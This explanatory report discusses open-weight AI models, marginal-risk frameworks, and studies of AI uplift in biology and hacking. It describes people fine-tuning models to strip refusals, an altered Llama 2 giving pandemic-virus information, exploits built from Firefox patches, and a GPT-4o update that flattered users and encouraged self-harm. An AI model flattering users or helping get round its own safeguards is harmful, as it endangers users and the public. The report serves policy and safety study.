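# Open-weight AI models, competition between developers, and safety in biology and cybersecurity

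## What are open-weight models, and why might they or competition weaken safety?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, such as a chatbot app or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models of both kinds. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publishing the weights of very capable models makes serious misuse easier, especially in biology and hacking. They also disagree about whether competition makes developers of either kind of model less careful.

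### Weights, and what people can do with them

A neural network, the type of program behind current language models, consists of many simple connected units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples, and the finished set holds what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, that many numbers would fit on a single large hard drive, so the model is easy to copy, though running it takes a good deal of specialised hardware. Producing such a model is far harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

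Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that alters an existing model's behaviour or skills, and it needs much less money and data than the original training. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can fine-tune one to work better in their language. Someone else can fine-tune the same model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a developer that is behind can also learn from a rival that keeps its weights private.

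### What a developer gives up by publishing

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are built into the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also filter out dangerous questions and answers, use staff and software to watch for abuse, check who its customers are, and ban users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review these controls in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find that publishing the weights eliminates most of them. A developer can ship filters with the weights, for instance, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

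| Control | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can try to trick the model into answering | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Run on the developer's servers | Users can leave them out |
| Identity checks and monitoring | The developer can vet customers and look for abuse | The developer cannot see private use |
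| Bans | The developer can close an account | Private users have no account to close |
| Fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only the users who install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from API-only to open-weight in twelve days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot opened the model to API customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. Until that date, the company could have limited or withdrawn the model for everyone. Since then, it has been able to do so only for customers who still use its servers.

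Closed models also carry risks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the ability of closed-model developers to mitigate misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient", compared with "almost none" for developers of open-weight models. Users get round the safeguards on closed models, and some developers of these models sell fine-tuning services, which can override trained refusals even though the weights stay private. Thieves could also steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025.

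### Degrees of openness, and why nobody can undo a release

Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of openness that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. Next come models that people can use only through one app, then models with an API, and then models whose API also allows fine-tuning. The large change comes at the next step, when developers let people download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. A few developers also publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

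Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but most releases lack the data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. This lack matters much more for science than for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model. Licences also offer little protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models, although Meta's licence terms explicitly prohibited that use.

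A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Copies also cross borders, so one country's decision to permit a release affects all the others. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a matter of shared international interest.

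### How far open-weight models trail

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models and Ergo was 177 days behind. For each model, he counted the days since a closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability.

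Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, so the longer figure may be more accurate for that period. All these gaps start at a closed model's public release, and developers may have reached the same level earlier with unreleased models.

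### Three claims about harm

The simplest worry is that a published model gives dangerous abilities directly to people who would misuse them. The model would have to help them do something harmful that they could not otherwise do as easily, someone would have to remove its safeguards, and they would have to be able to run the modified model. There is little doubt that safeguards can be removed, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable them.

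Running a modified model is more of an obstacle, at least for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the hardware and expertise needed to serve and fine-tune such models concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one skilled team could strip the safeguards and repost the model for people who couldn't have done that work themselves. Something similar has already happened with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is good evidence that people strip safeguards from models and share them on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much a language model would help an attacker with biology or hacking.

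Competition could weaken safety even if nobody published weights. A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and if the rival's release goes badly, much of the harm falls on other people. Under that pressure, developers might test less, release sooner, or drop safeguards that slow the product down or irritate customers. Economists and policy researchers call this pattern a race to the bottom. Bengio and colleagues see a version of it between governments, which may hesitate to impose safety measures if they think other countries won't. This argument rests mostly on incentives, though, and some incentives favor caution, since a company that causes a disaster faces lawsuits, lost business and a ruined reputation. The only way to tell which incentives are stronger is to look at what developers have done.

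Open releases may also weaken safety by intensifying competition. An open release narrows the lead of every developer ahead of it, because rivals can study the model and build on it, and customers can switch to it. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, one widely used index placed it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Moonshot charged half as much for access. A developer whose lead shrinks has more reason to hurry, and it can argue that its own caution achieves nothing if another company will publish a similar model in a few months. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Restraint by any single publisher of open models also changes less because many others release them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models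 and describes far more developers releasing open ones.

The loop can also run in the other direction, because a developer that cannot sell the best model may publish a good one to win users, which narrows the leaders' margin again. The strength of the whole effect depends partly on the capability gap. At the pace Raschka measured, a closed developer that withheld a new general ability would keep it out of public circulation for roughly three months, provided that no other closed developer released it first. That is enough time to patch some software, but very little time to build a vaccine stockpile.

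### What defenders of open release reply

The most direct reply is that the information is already available through textbooks, scientific papers, search engines, hacking tools and earlier models, so a new release matters only for its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to theirs. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But marginal risk depends heavily on what a release is compared with. Almost any release looks harmless next to last month's open models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

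Supporters of open weights also argue that publication makes people safer. Some research into how models work requires the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers run safety studies on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can check a developer's claims. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data in-house, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Closed developers can offer only some of these benefits by giving researchers special access. However, attackers can download the same weights on the same day, so whether publication makes people safer overall depends on whether defenders or attackers make faster use of them.

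A more suspicious reply is that closed developers have a commercial motive to warn about open models. They lose sales to cheap open models, and a rule that made publishing weights difficult would remove competitors that they have trouble beating on price. The United Nations panel warns that a concentrated AI market can let firms charge high prices and can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. A commercial interest is a reason to check a warning against independent evidence, but it does not make the warning false. Publishers of open models have interests too. For example, Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. Open developers can also take precautions. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after further evaluation.

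### Why biology is in dispute

In biology, the worst case is very large, but the evidence about it is limited. An engineered pathogen could spread far from where someone released it, and the knowledge that would help a weapon-maker overlaps with what medical researchers need every day. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that, in general, the skills that make advanced models valuable seem to be the ones that make them dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That is a weak finding, and the United Nations panel still lists the size of this risk as a question science cannot yet answer with confidence. Turning a model's text into an outbreak would take materials, time and laboratory skill, and the disagreement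 is largely about how much of the skill a model can supply. Defence also depends on physical measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines.

### Why cybersecurity is in dispute

Hacking needs no laboratory, because an attack on a computer system consists largely of code and commands, which a model can write and, given the right tools, carry out. AI companies have already caught criminals and state-linked groups using their models in real operations, so few people doubt that misuse occurs; the disagreement is about how much worse open weights make it. Attackers and defenders also need nearly the same skill, since a model that finds a flaw in a program helps the software's maker to fix it and an intruder to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can limit the offensive ability without losing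 the defensive one. Software makers can send a fix to millions of machines within days, which has no close equivalent in biology. But those machines stay exposed until the fix arrives, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracker describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

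## What is marginal risk, and what should a release be compared with?

Defenders of open weights argue that a release matters only for what it adds to the risk people already face. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that argument into a method. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities, and several worked at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The paper's definition of marginal risk covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, and allows comparison with closed models as well as older technologies.

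They were trying to explain why researchers studying similar models kept reaching opposite conclusions. One would show that an open model gave accurate information about a pandemic virus, and another would answer that the same information was on the internet. Both could be right, because they were describing different parts of the problem.

### The six steps

The method borrows from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency would use the same model differently. The second and third steps are to describe how much harm of this kind already happens without open models and which defences already limit it, from spam filters to criminal law. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk.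 The fifth is to estimate how easily defenders could respond, including with AI of their own, and the sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, the fine-tuned models ran on an ordinary laptop, and there were many real cases of harm.

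Marginal risk assessments go out of date quickly, at least in hacking. The "low" rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and it rests on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs checking again after GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks in October 2026, and the old rating should not be carried forward.

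They also applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but the study of child sexual abuse material. The table gives their findings on a biology study by Gopal and colleagues and a hacking study by Seger and colleagues, both from 2023.

| Step | Biology (Gopal and colleagues) | Hacking (Seger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
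| Threat | Clear: untrained people obtain or make a pandemic virus | Partial: malware in general, with no particular attacker |
| Existing risk | Missing: nothing on how a terrorist would proceed without a model | Missing: nothing on how common malware attacks are or what harm they do |
| Existing defences | Partial: scarce expertise and immunity, but not controls on materials | Partial: rewards for reporting flaws, but not how well they work |
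| Evidence of added risk | Missing: no comparison with the internet | Missing: no incident involving an open model, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Ease of defence | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work | Partial: does not estimate how far defences would reduce the added risk |
| Uncertainty | Missing | Missing: calls the balance of attack and defence tentative but does not analyse it |

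An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as the authors stress, but it cannot show by itself that open models add risk. The poor results also partly reflect how the authors chose the studies, since they did not require that a study had attempted a comparison. A missing comparison is also no evidence that the added risk is small. The size of that risk remains unknown until somebody measures it, for instance in an uplift trial, where some people work with a model and others without.

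As its authors admit, the method covers only known kinds of misuse, and it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk or consider the drawbacks of keeping a model closed. A developer can therefore use it to assess how much danger a release would add, but not to decide whether to go ahead.

### How the US government used the idea

Five months later, marginal risk became the basis of official advice to the US president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, had asked the public about open weights and received 332 comments. Commenters as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted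 or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, develop indicators and thresholds, and be ready to restrict access later.

NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, the background chapter of the same report, sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. It must also exceed the risk from weights that are already public. Because a risk must meet all three conditions, the smallest of these differences determines whether it counts as marginal, so the definition is demanding for anyone who wants a restriction.

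NTIA defended the approach on grounds of fairness, because without it governments might restrict open models more tightly than other equally dangerous systems. But the agency added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also saw a problem with timing, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their results therefore describe the baseline, and the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

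### One release, three answers

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a release's risk. In an invented example, a developer is about to publish a model that scores 62 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous task. People score 40 with web search alone, 60 with the best existing open model, and 75 with the best closed model.

| Baseline | Baseline score | What the release adds | What the comparison is good for |
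|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 40 | 22 | Tracking how far AI in general has raised the danger |
| Best existing open model | 60 | 2 | Estimating what this one decision would change |
| Best closed model | 75 | Nothing (13 below) | Finding out whether the ability is new |

Of the 22 points, this release adds 2 and earlier open models account for the other 20. Those models will stay available whatever this developer does, so someone deciding about this release alone has good reason to look at the 2 points. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines or harden its networks should look at all 22, because an attacker benefits from all of them, whichever company released the models.

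*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of the policies' wording. Amazon's policy mentioned internet search as an existing tool, and Microsoft's mentioned current open-weight models. Meta's policy counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, if two models each made the same attack possible, Meta's test could count neither as critical, because an attacker without one could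 use the other.

The smaller number can also mislead, because attackers may not already be using the model that scores 60. According to Williams and colleagues, a second risky model would leave the danger of misuse unchanged if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. If the existing open model is obscure and awkward to install, and the new one comes from a famous company with simple instructions, the release could increase the risk by much more than the two-point difference implies.

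A difference in test scores does not directly measure a difference in harm. Two points might be noise, or they might separate a step that usually fails from one that usually works. The result also depends on who is being tested, because a model could raise a beginner's score by 22 points without helping a professional at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies' thresholds often do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

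The sensible pre-AI baseline differs between biology and cybersecurity. In biology, web search and textbooks are a reasonable start because much of the written knowledge is public, but an analyst also has to account for the laboratory skill and materials an attacker would still need. In cybersecurity, web search alone is too weak a baseline, because attackers had fuzzers and free attack kits long before language models. A fairer baseline is a person using the standard tools against software with its current defences, which change whenever someone fixes a flaw.

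### Why a closed model is a doubtful baseline

Comparing the release with the best closed model already on sale, which scores 75, may understate the risk. That score may have been measured with the model's safeguards off, while a would-be attacker gets the version with them on. If the safeguards leave the attacker no better off than with web search, the baseline is 40 and the new model adds 22. If the attacker can easily trick the closed model into full cooperation, the baseline is 75 and the release adds nothing.

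So the comparison depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, which has to be measured. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer. It takes just as much evidence to show that criminals can already use a closed model's full ability. The comparison can also change whenever the closed developer improves its safeguards, whereas the open model will still score at least 62 in five years.

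These increases are minimums because fine-tuning could raise the open model's score. If the score rose from 62 to 70, the release would add 30 points over web search and 10 over the best existing open model, assuming nobody could improve that model in the same way. A fair comparison is therefore between the modified open model, modified versions of other open models, and the closed model as attackers can use it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and gave such comparisons more weight than it had for earlier releases.

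### How small additions compound

Each open model released becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the example, ten earlier releases could each have added two points, raising the score from 40 to 60. A rule that allowed any release adding less than three points would have allowed all ten, and would allow the new model too.

Risk grows faster when each release adds a percentage of the existing risk, because the increases compound. If every release adds a share *g*, the risk after *n* releases is (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> times the original. At 10% per release, the risk is 1.46 times the original after four releases, 1.61 times after five and 2.14 times after eight. Eight releases therefore more than double the risk, although each passed the same test. Anyone who had decided beforehand that society should accept at most a 50% increase would have had to stop before the fifth release, even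 though it would have added the same 10% as each earlier one.

Bengio and colleagues warn about this build-up, but they also raise the more basic problem that it is hard to estimate how a model will change risk once people are using it. Each problem makes the other worse. If a developer can't tell an increase of 5% from one of 15%, it may approve both as small, but eight increases of 5% raise the risk by about 48%, while eight of 15% slightly more than triple it. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument more bluntly. It objects less to any one developer's reasoning than to making that reasoning a general policy, because the policy leaves everyone with risks that nobody would have accepted at the start.

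Nobody has measured a growth rate of this kind for open-weight models, and real risk need not grow so steadily. Defences can improve between releases. If defenders removed 5% of the remaining risk after each release, eight releases would raise the total by about 42% instead of 114%, and if they removed 10%, the total would fall slightly. In biology, growth could also level off if models had supplied all the knowledge they could and a lack of laboratory skill was the remaining obstacle. The arithmetic shows that a series of individually reasonable approvals can lead to a bad result. Whether this has happened depends on how fast defences improve, which testing one release at a time does not measure.

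### Fixed limits and their difficulties

An alternative is a fixed limit on risk, which does not loosen when another company builds something more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

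AI developers cannot easily copy this. Aircraft engineers can draw on component tests and a long record of flights. Williams and colleagues explain that AI catastrophes would be rare and would depend heavily on circumstances, and that there is little data from which to estimate their probability. Most developers therefore set limits on capability instead, and each level of capability triggers particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold captures mainly whether harm is possible, and often leaves out outside conditions such as who the attackers are. It is possible to compare two models even when nobody knows the absolute danger of either.

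A fixed limit is also less useful once a public model has exceeded it. If the limit in the invented example is 50, the developer must keep the new model's weights private, but attackers can still download the model that scores 60. The rule prevents this developer from releasing its model and makes the public only slightly safer. If the same rule had been in force when the best open models scored 48, it would have prevented nearly all of the later increase. A limit on open weights therefore does the most good when governments or developers set it above what is already public, so they have to agree on it before the dangerous model exists and before there is much evidence about that model.

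European transport regulation also uses a relative test. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. This suits transport better than AI because a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so successive approvals keep risk steady or lower it. A new open model adds to the earlier ones, which nobody can withdraw from use.

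### Can one framework use both?

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. Their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026, bases how thoroughly a developer should check a model on its marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry.

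The decision to release rests on something closer to a fixed limit. The framework adopts "red lines", meaning unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and hacking, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Developers are to consider four things together:

- where and how people will deploy the model
- who might misuse it or otherwise cause harm with it
- what it can do, including after a well-resourced team has fine-tuned it
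- how well society could withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace the fourth, so the same model could be too dangerous to release today but acceptable later if DNA-order screening or network security improves. The threshold is lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot give careful users access while keeping dangerous ones out.

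The result places each model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model. A yellow model calls for a narrower release, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers only, and developers suspend the release of a red model. The framework also calls for new tests after any material change to a model. Because small increases can compound, it includes periodic reviews of whether the general trend in capabilities means the threshold should change.

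This answers part of the compounding objection. A red line stays fixed even if a competitor's model crosses it, so a model that crosses it should not be released, however little risk it adds. Counting society's defences is also an improvement, because they largely determine whether repeated small increases in risk build up. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and context.

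But the rule about effort brings back the moving baseline. Suppose the best closed model scores 75 today and 95 in a year. An open model that scores 75 would need standardised evaluation if it were released today, but would get only the lightest checks in a year, because it would then be well below the frontier. It would be no less useful to an attacker by then, unless defences had improved, and light checks are less likely to reveal that it has crossed a red line. Tying the amount of testing to absolute ability, or to the distance from a fixed pre-AI baseline, would avoid this problem.

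The other parts rely heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues give no formula for weighing the four factors and no figure for how much lower the threshold for open weights should be. They refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but anyone anywhere can download open weights, so the relevant society may be the least prepared one. This is a particular worry with an infectious disease. The cumulative review has no timetable and is left to individual developers. This is a weak arrangement because many companies contribute to the cumulative risk, and each can review its own releases honestly and still miss the combined effect.

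*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. In the invented example, a developer following this advice would publish both the 22 and the 2. A regulator could then cap the larger number at, say, 30, which would leave room for four more releases of two points each. Someone would have to decide which developers could make those releases, and a first-come, first-served rule would give every developer a reason to hurry.

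## How much does AI add to the biological knowledge people can already get?

Since 2023, researchers have tested the claim that language models only repeat biological information people can already find, mostly by giving people tasks with and without a model. On written and computer-based problems, models now help beginners much more than a search engine does. The only large laboratory trial found no clear gain, but it used models from mid-2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably stronger.

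### The first studies

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues described a 2023 exercise in which MIT students without scientific training asked chatbots about starting a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested possible pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. Later that year, Gopal and colleagues tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 at a hackathon where participants played attackers who wanted to obtain and release a pandemic virus. The participants typed openly malicious requests into the original model and into a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original usually refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining the virus.

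This was useful evidence of how much the refusals had blocked. But unlike later studies, neither experiment had a control group that used only the internet, an omission that Kapoor and colleagues criticised in the study by Gopal and colleagues.

The research institute RAND ran one of the first experiments on this question. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and even the plans made with a model had major flaws. But with only twelve teams divided among three groups, the study could detect only a very large effect. The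 models also had their usual safeguards and refused some requests, so the results are a poor guide to the risk from an open-weight model that someone has modified.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was a larger study, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version of the model that answered risky questions. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for the accuracy of their written answers and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all were positive, and with about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Both control-group studies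 also tested models that are now far out of date, and neither included laboratory work.

### Tacit knowledge

Whether laboratory work would have changed the results depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down. Examples are judging by eye whether cells are healthy and handling samples without contaminating them. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may lack some of this skill, and a beginner may be unable to learn it from written advice anyway. If an attack requires a lot of tacit knowledge, even a model that answers every question correctly may not help a beginner much.

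History gives this argument some support. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how state weapons programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo struggled with biology despite having money and trained scientists. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the same argument to AI, saying that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds evidence from working scientists. It describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work.

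Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and spot common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so expert judgement may be unnecessary.

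Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering living organisms each year. But most of those people had teachers, which Olvera considers essential. A better test is to put beginners in a laboratory without teachers and measure how much a model helps them.

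### A test of laboratory advice

Before anyone had done that on a large scale, SecureBio tried to measure part of the tacit knowledge with a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which it describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

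Virologists then answered questions chosen to match the areas they had named as their strongest. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and the model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

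The expert score of 22% is surprisingly low, partly because of the test's format. In the multiple-choice version, a test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, with no wrong ones, so a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 on a four-statement question and far less often on a longer one. The answer key is also based on what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned the consensus of the field, which any individual expert knows only in part. It has also found cases where several models' answers differ from the key in the same way, which makes higher scores harder to interpret.

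The results are strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat what a web search would find, because SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer. They don't show that a model can turn a beginner into a virologist, because in the test an expert has already noticed the problem, described it precisely and supplied a useful picture, and a beginner might do none of this. The test also doesn't measure whether someone could carry out the advice. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the same problem in developers' own tests, after Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action".

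### Two trials of beginners

Two studies published in early 2026 compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on problems that people could solve at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

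| | Computer-based study (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Groups | 10 people alternated between having models and not; 47 worked under one condition | 77 people with models and 76 without, assigned at random |
| Work | Problems from eight test sets, taking up to 13 hours | Five hands-on tasks over eight weeks |
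| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Internet only | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Internet and models | About 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Estimated effect | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The two effects in the last row use different measures. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, while a risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. Zhang and colleagues say beginners were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but a rise from 5% to 17% is closer to 3.4 times, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while the experts in this comparison scored 22.2%. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four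 test sets with an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a test of general molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while beginners using models scored 25.3%. Many participants evidently overruled good advice or asked poor questions. Safeguards posed little obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

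The computer-based study probably overstates how much models add to the internet. Several of its test sets came from SecureBio, and the virology set contains only questions that web search had already failed to answer, so the control group was bound to do badly. On a long virology problem where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, people with models scored no better than people without them (53.4% versus 58.2%). Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding and explaining the right source. That help would still matter to a beginner who doesn't know which paper to look for.

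Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran the laboratory trial. Participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and they received safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers gave them goals without methods, and they worked over 39 four-hour sessions. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The companies' safety filters were off, so the conditions were closer to using a modified open-weight model than an ordinary chatbot.

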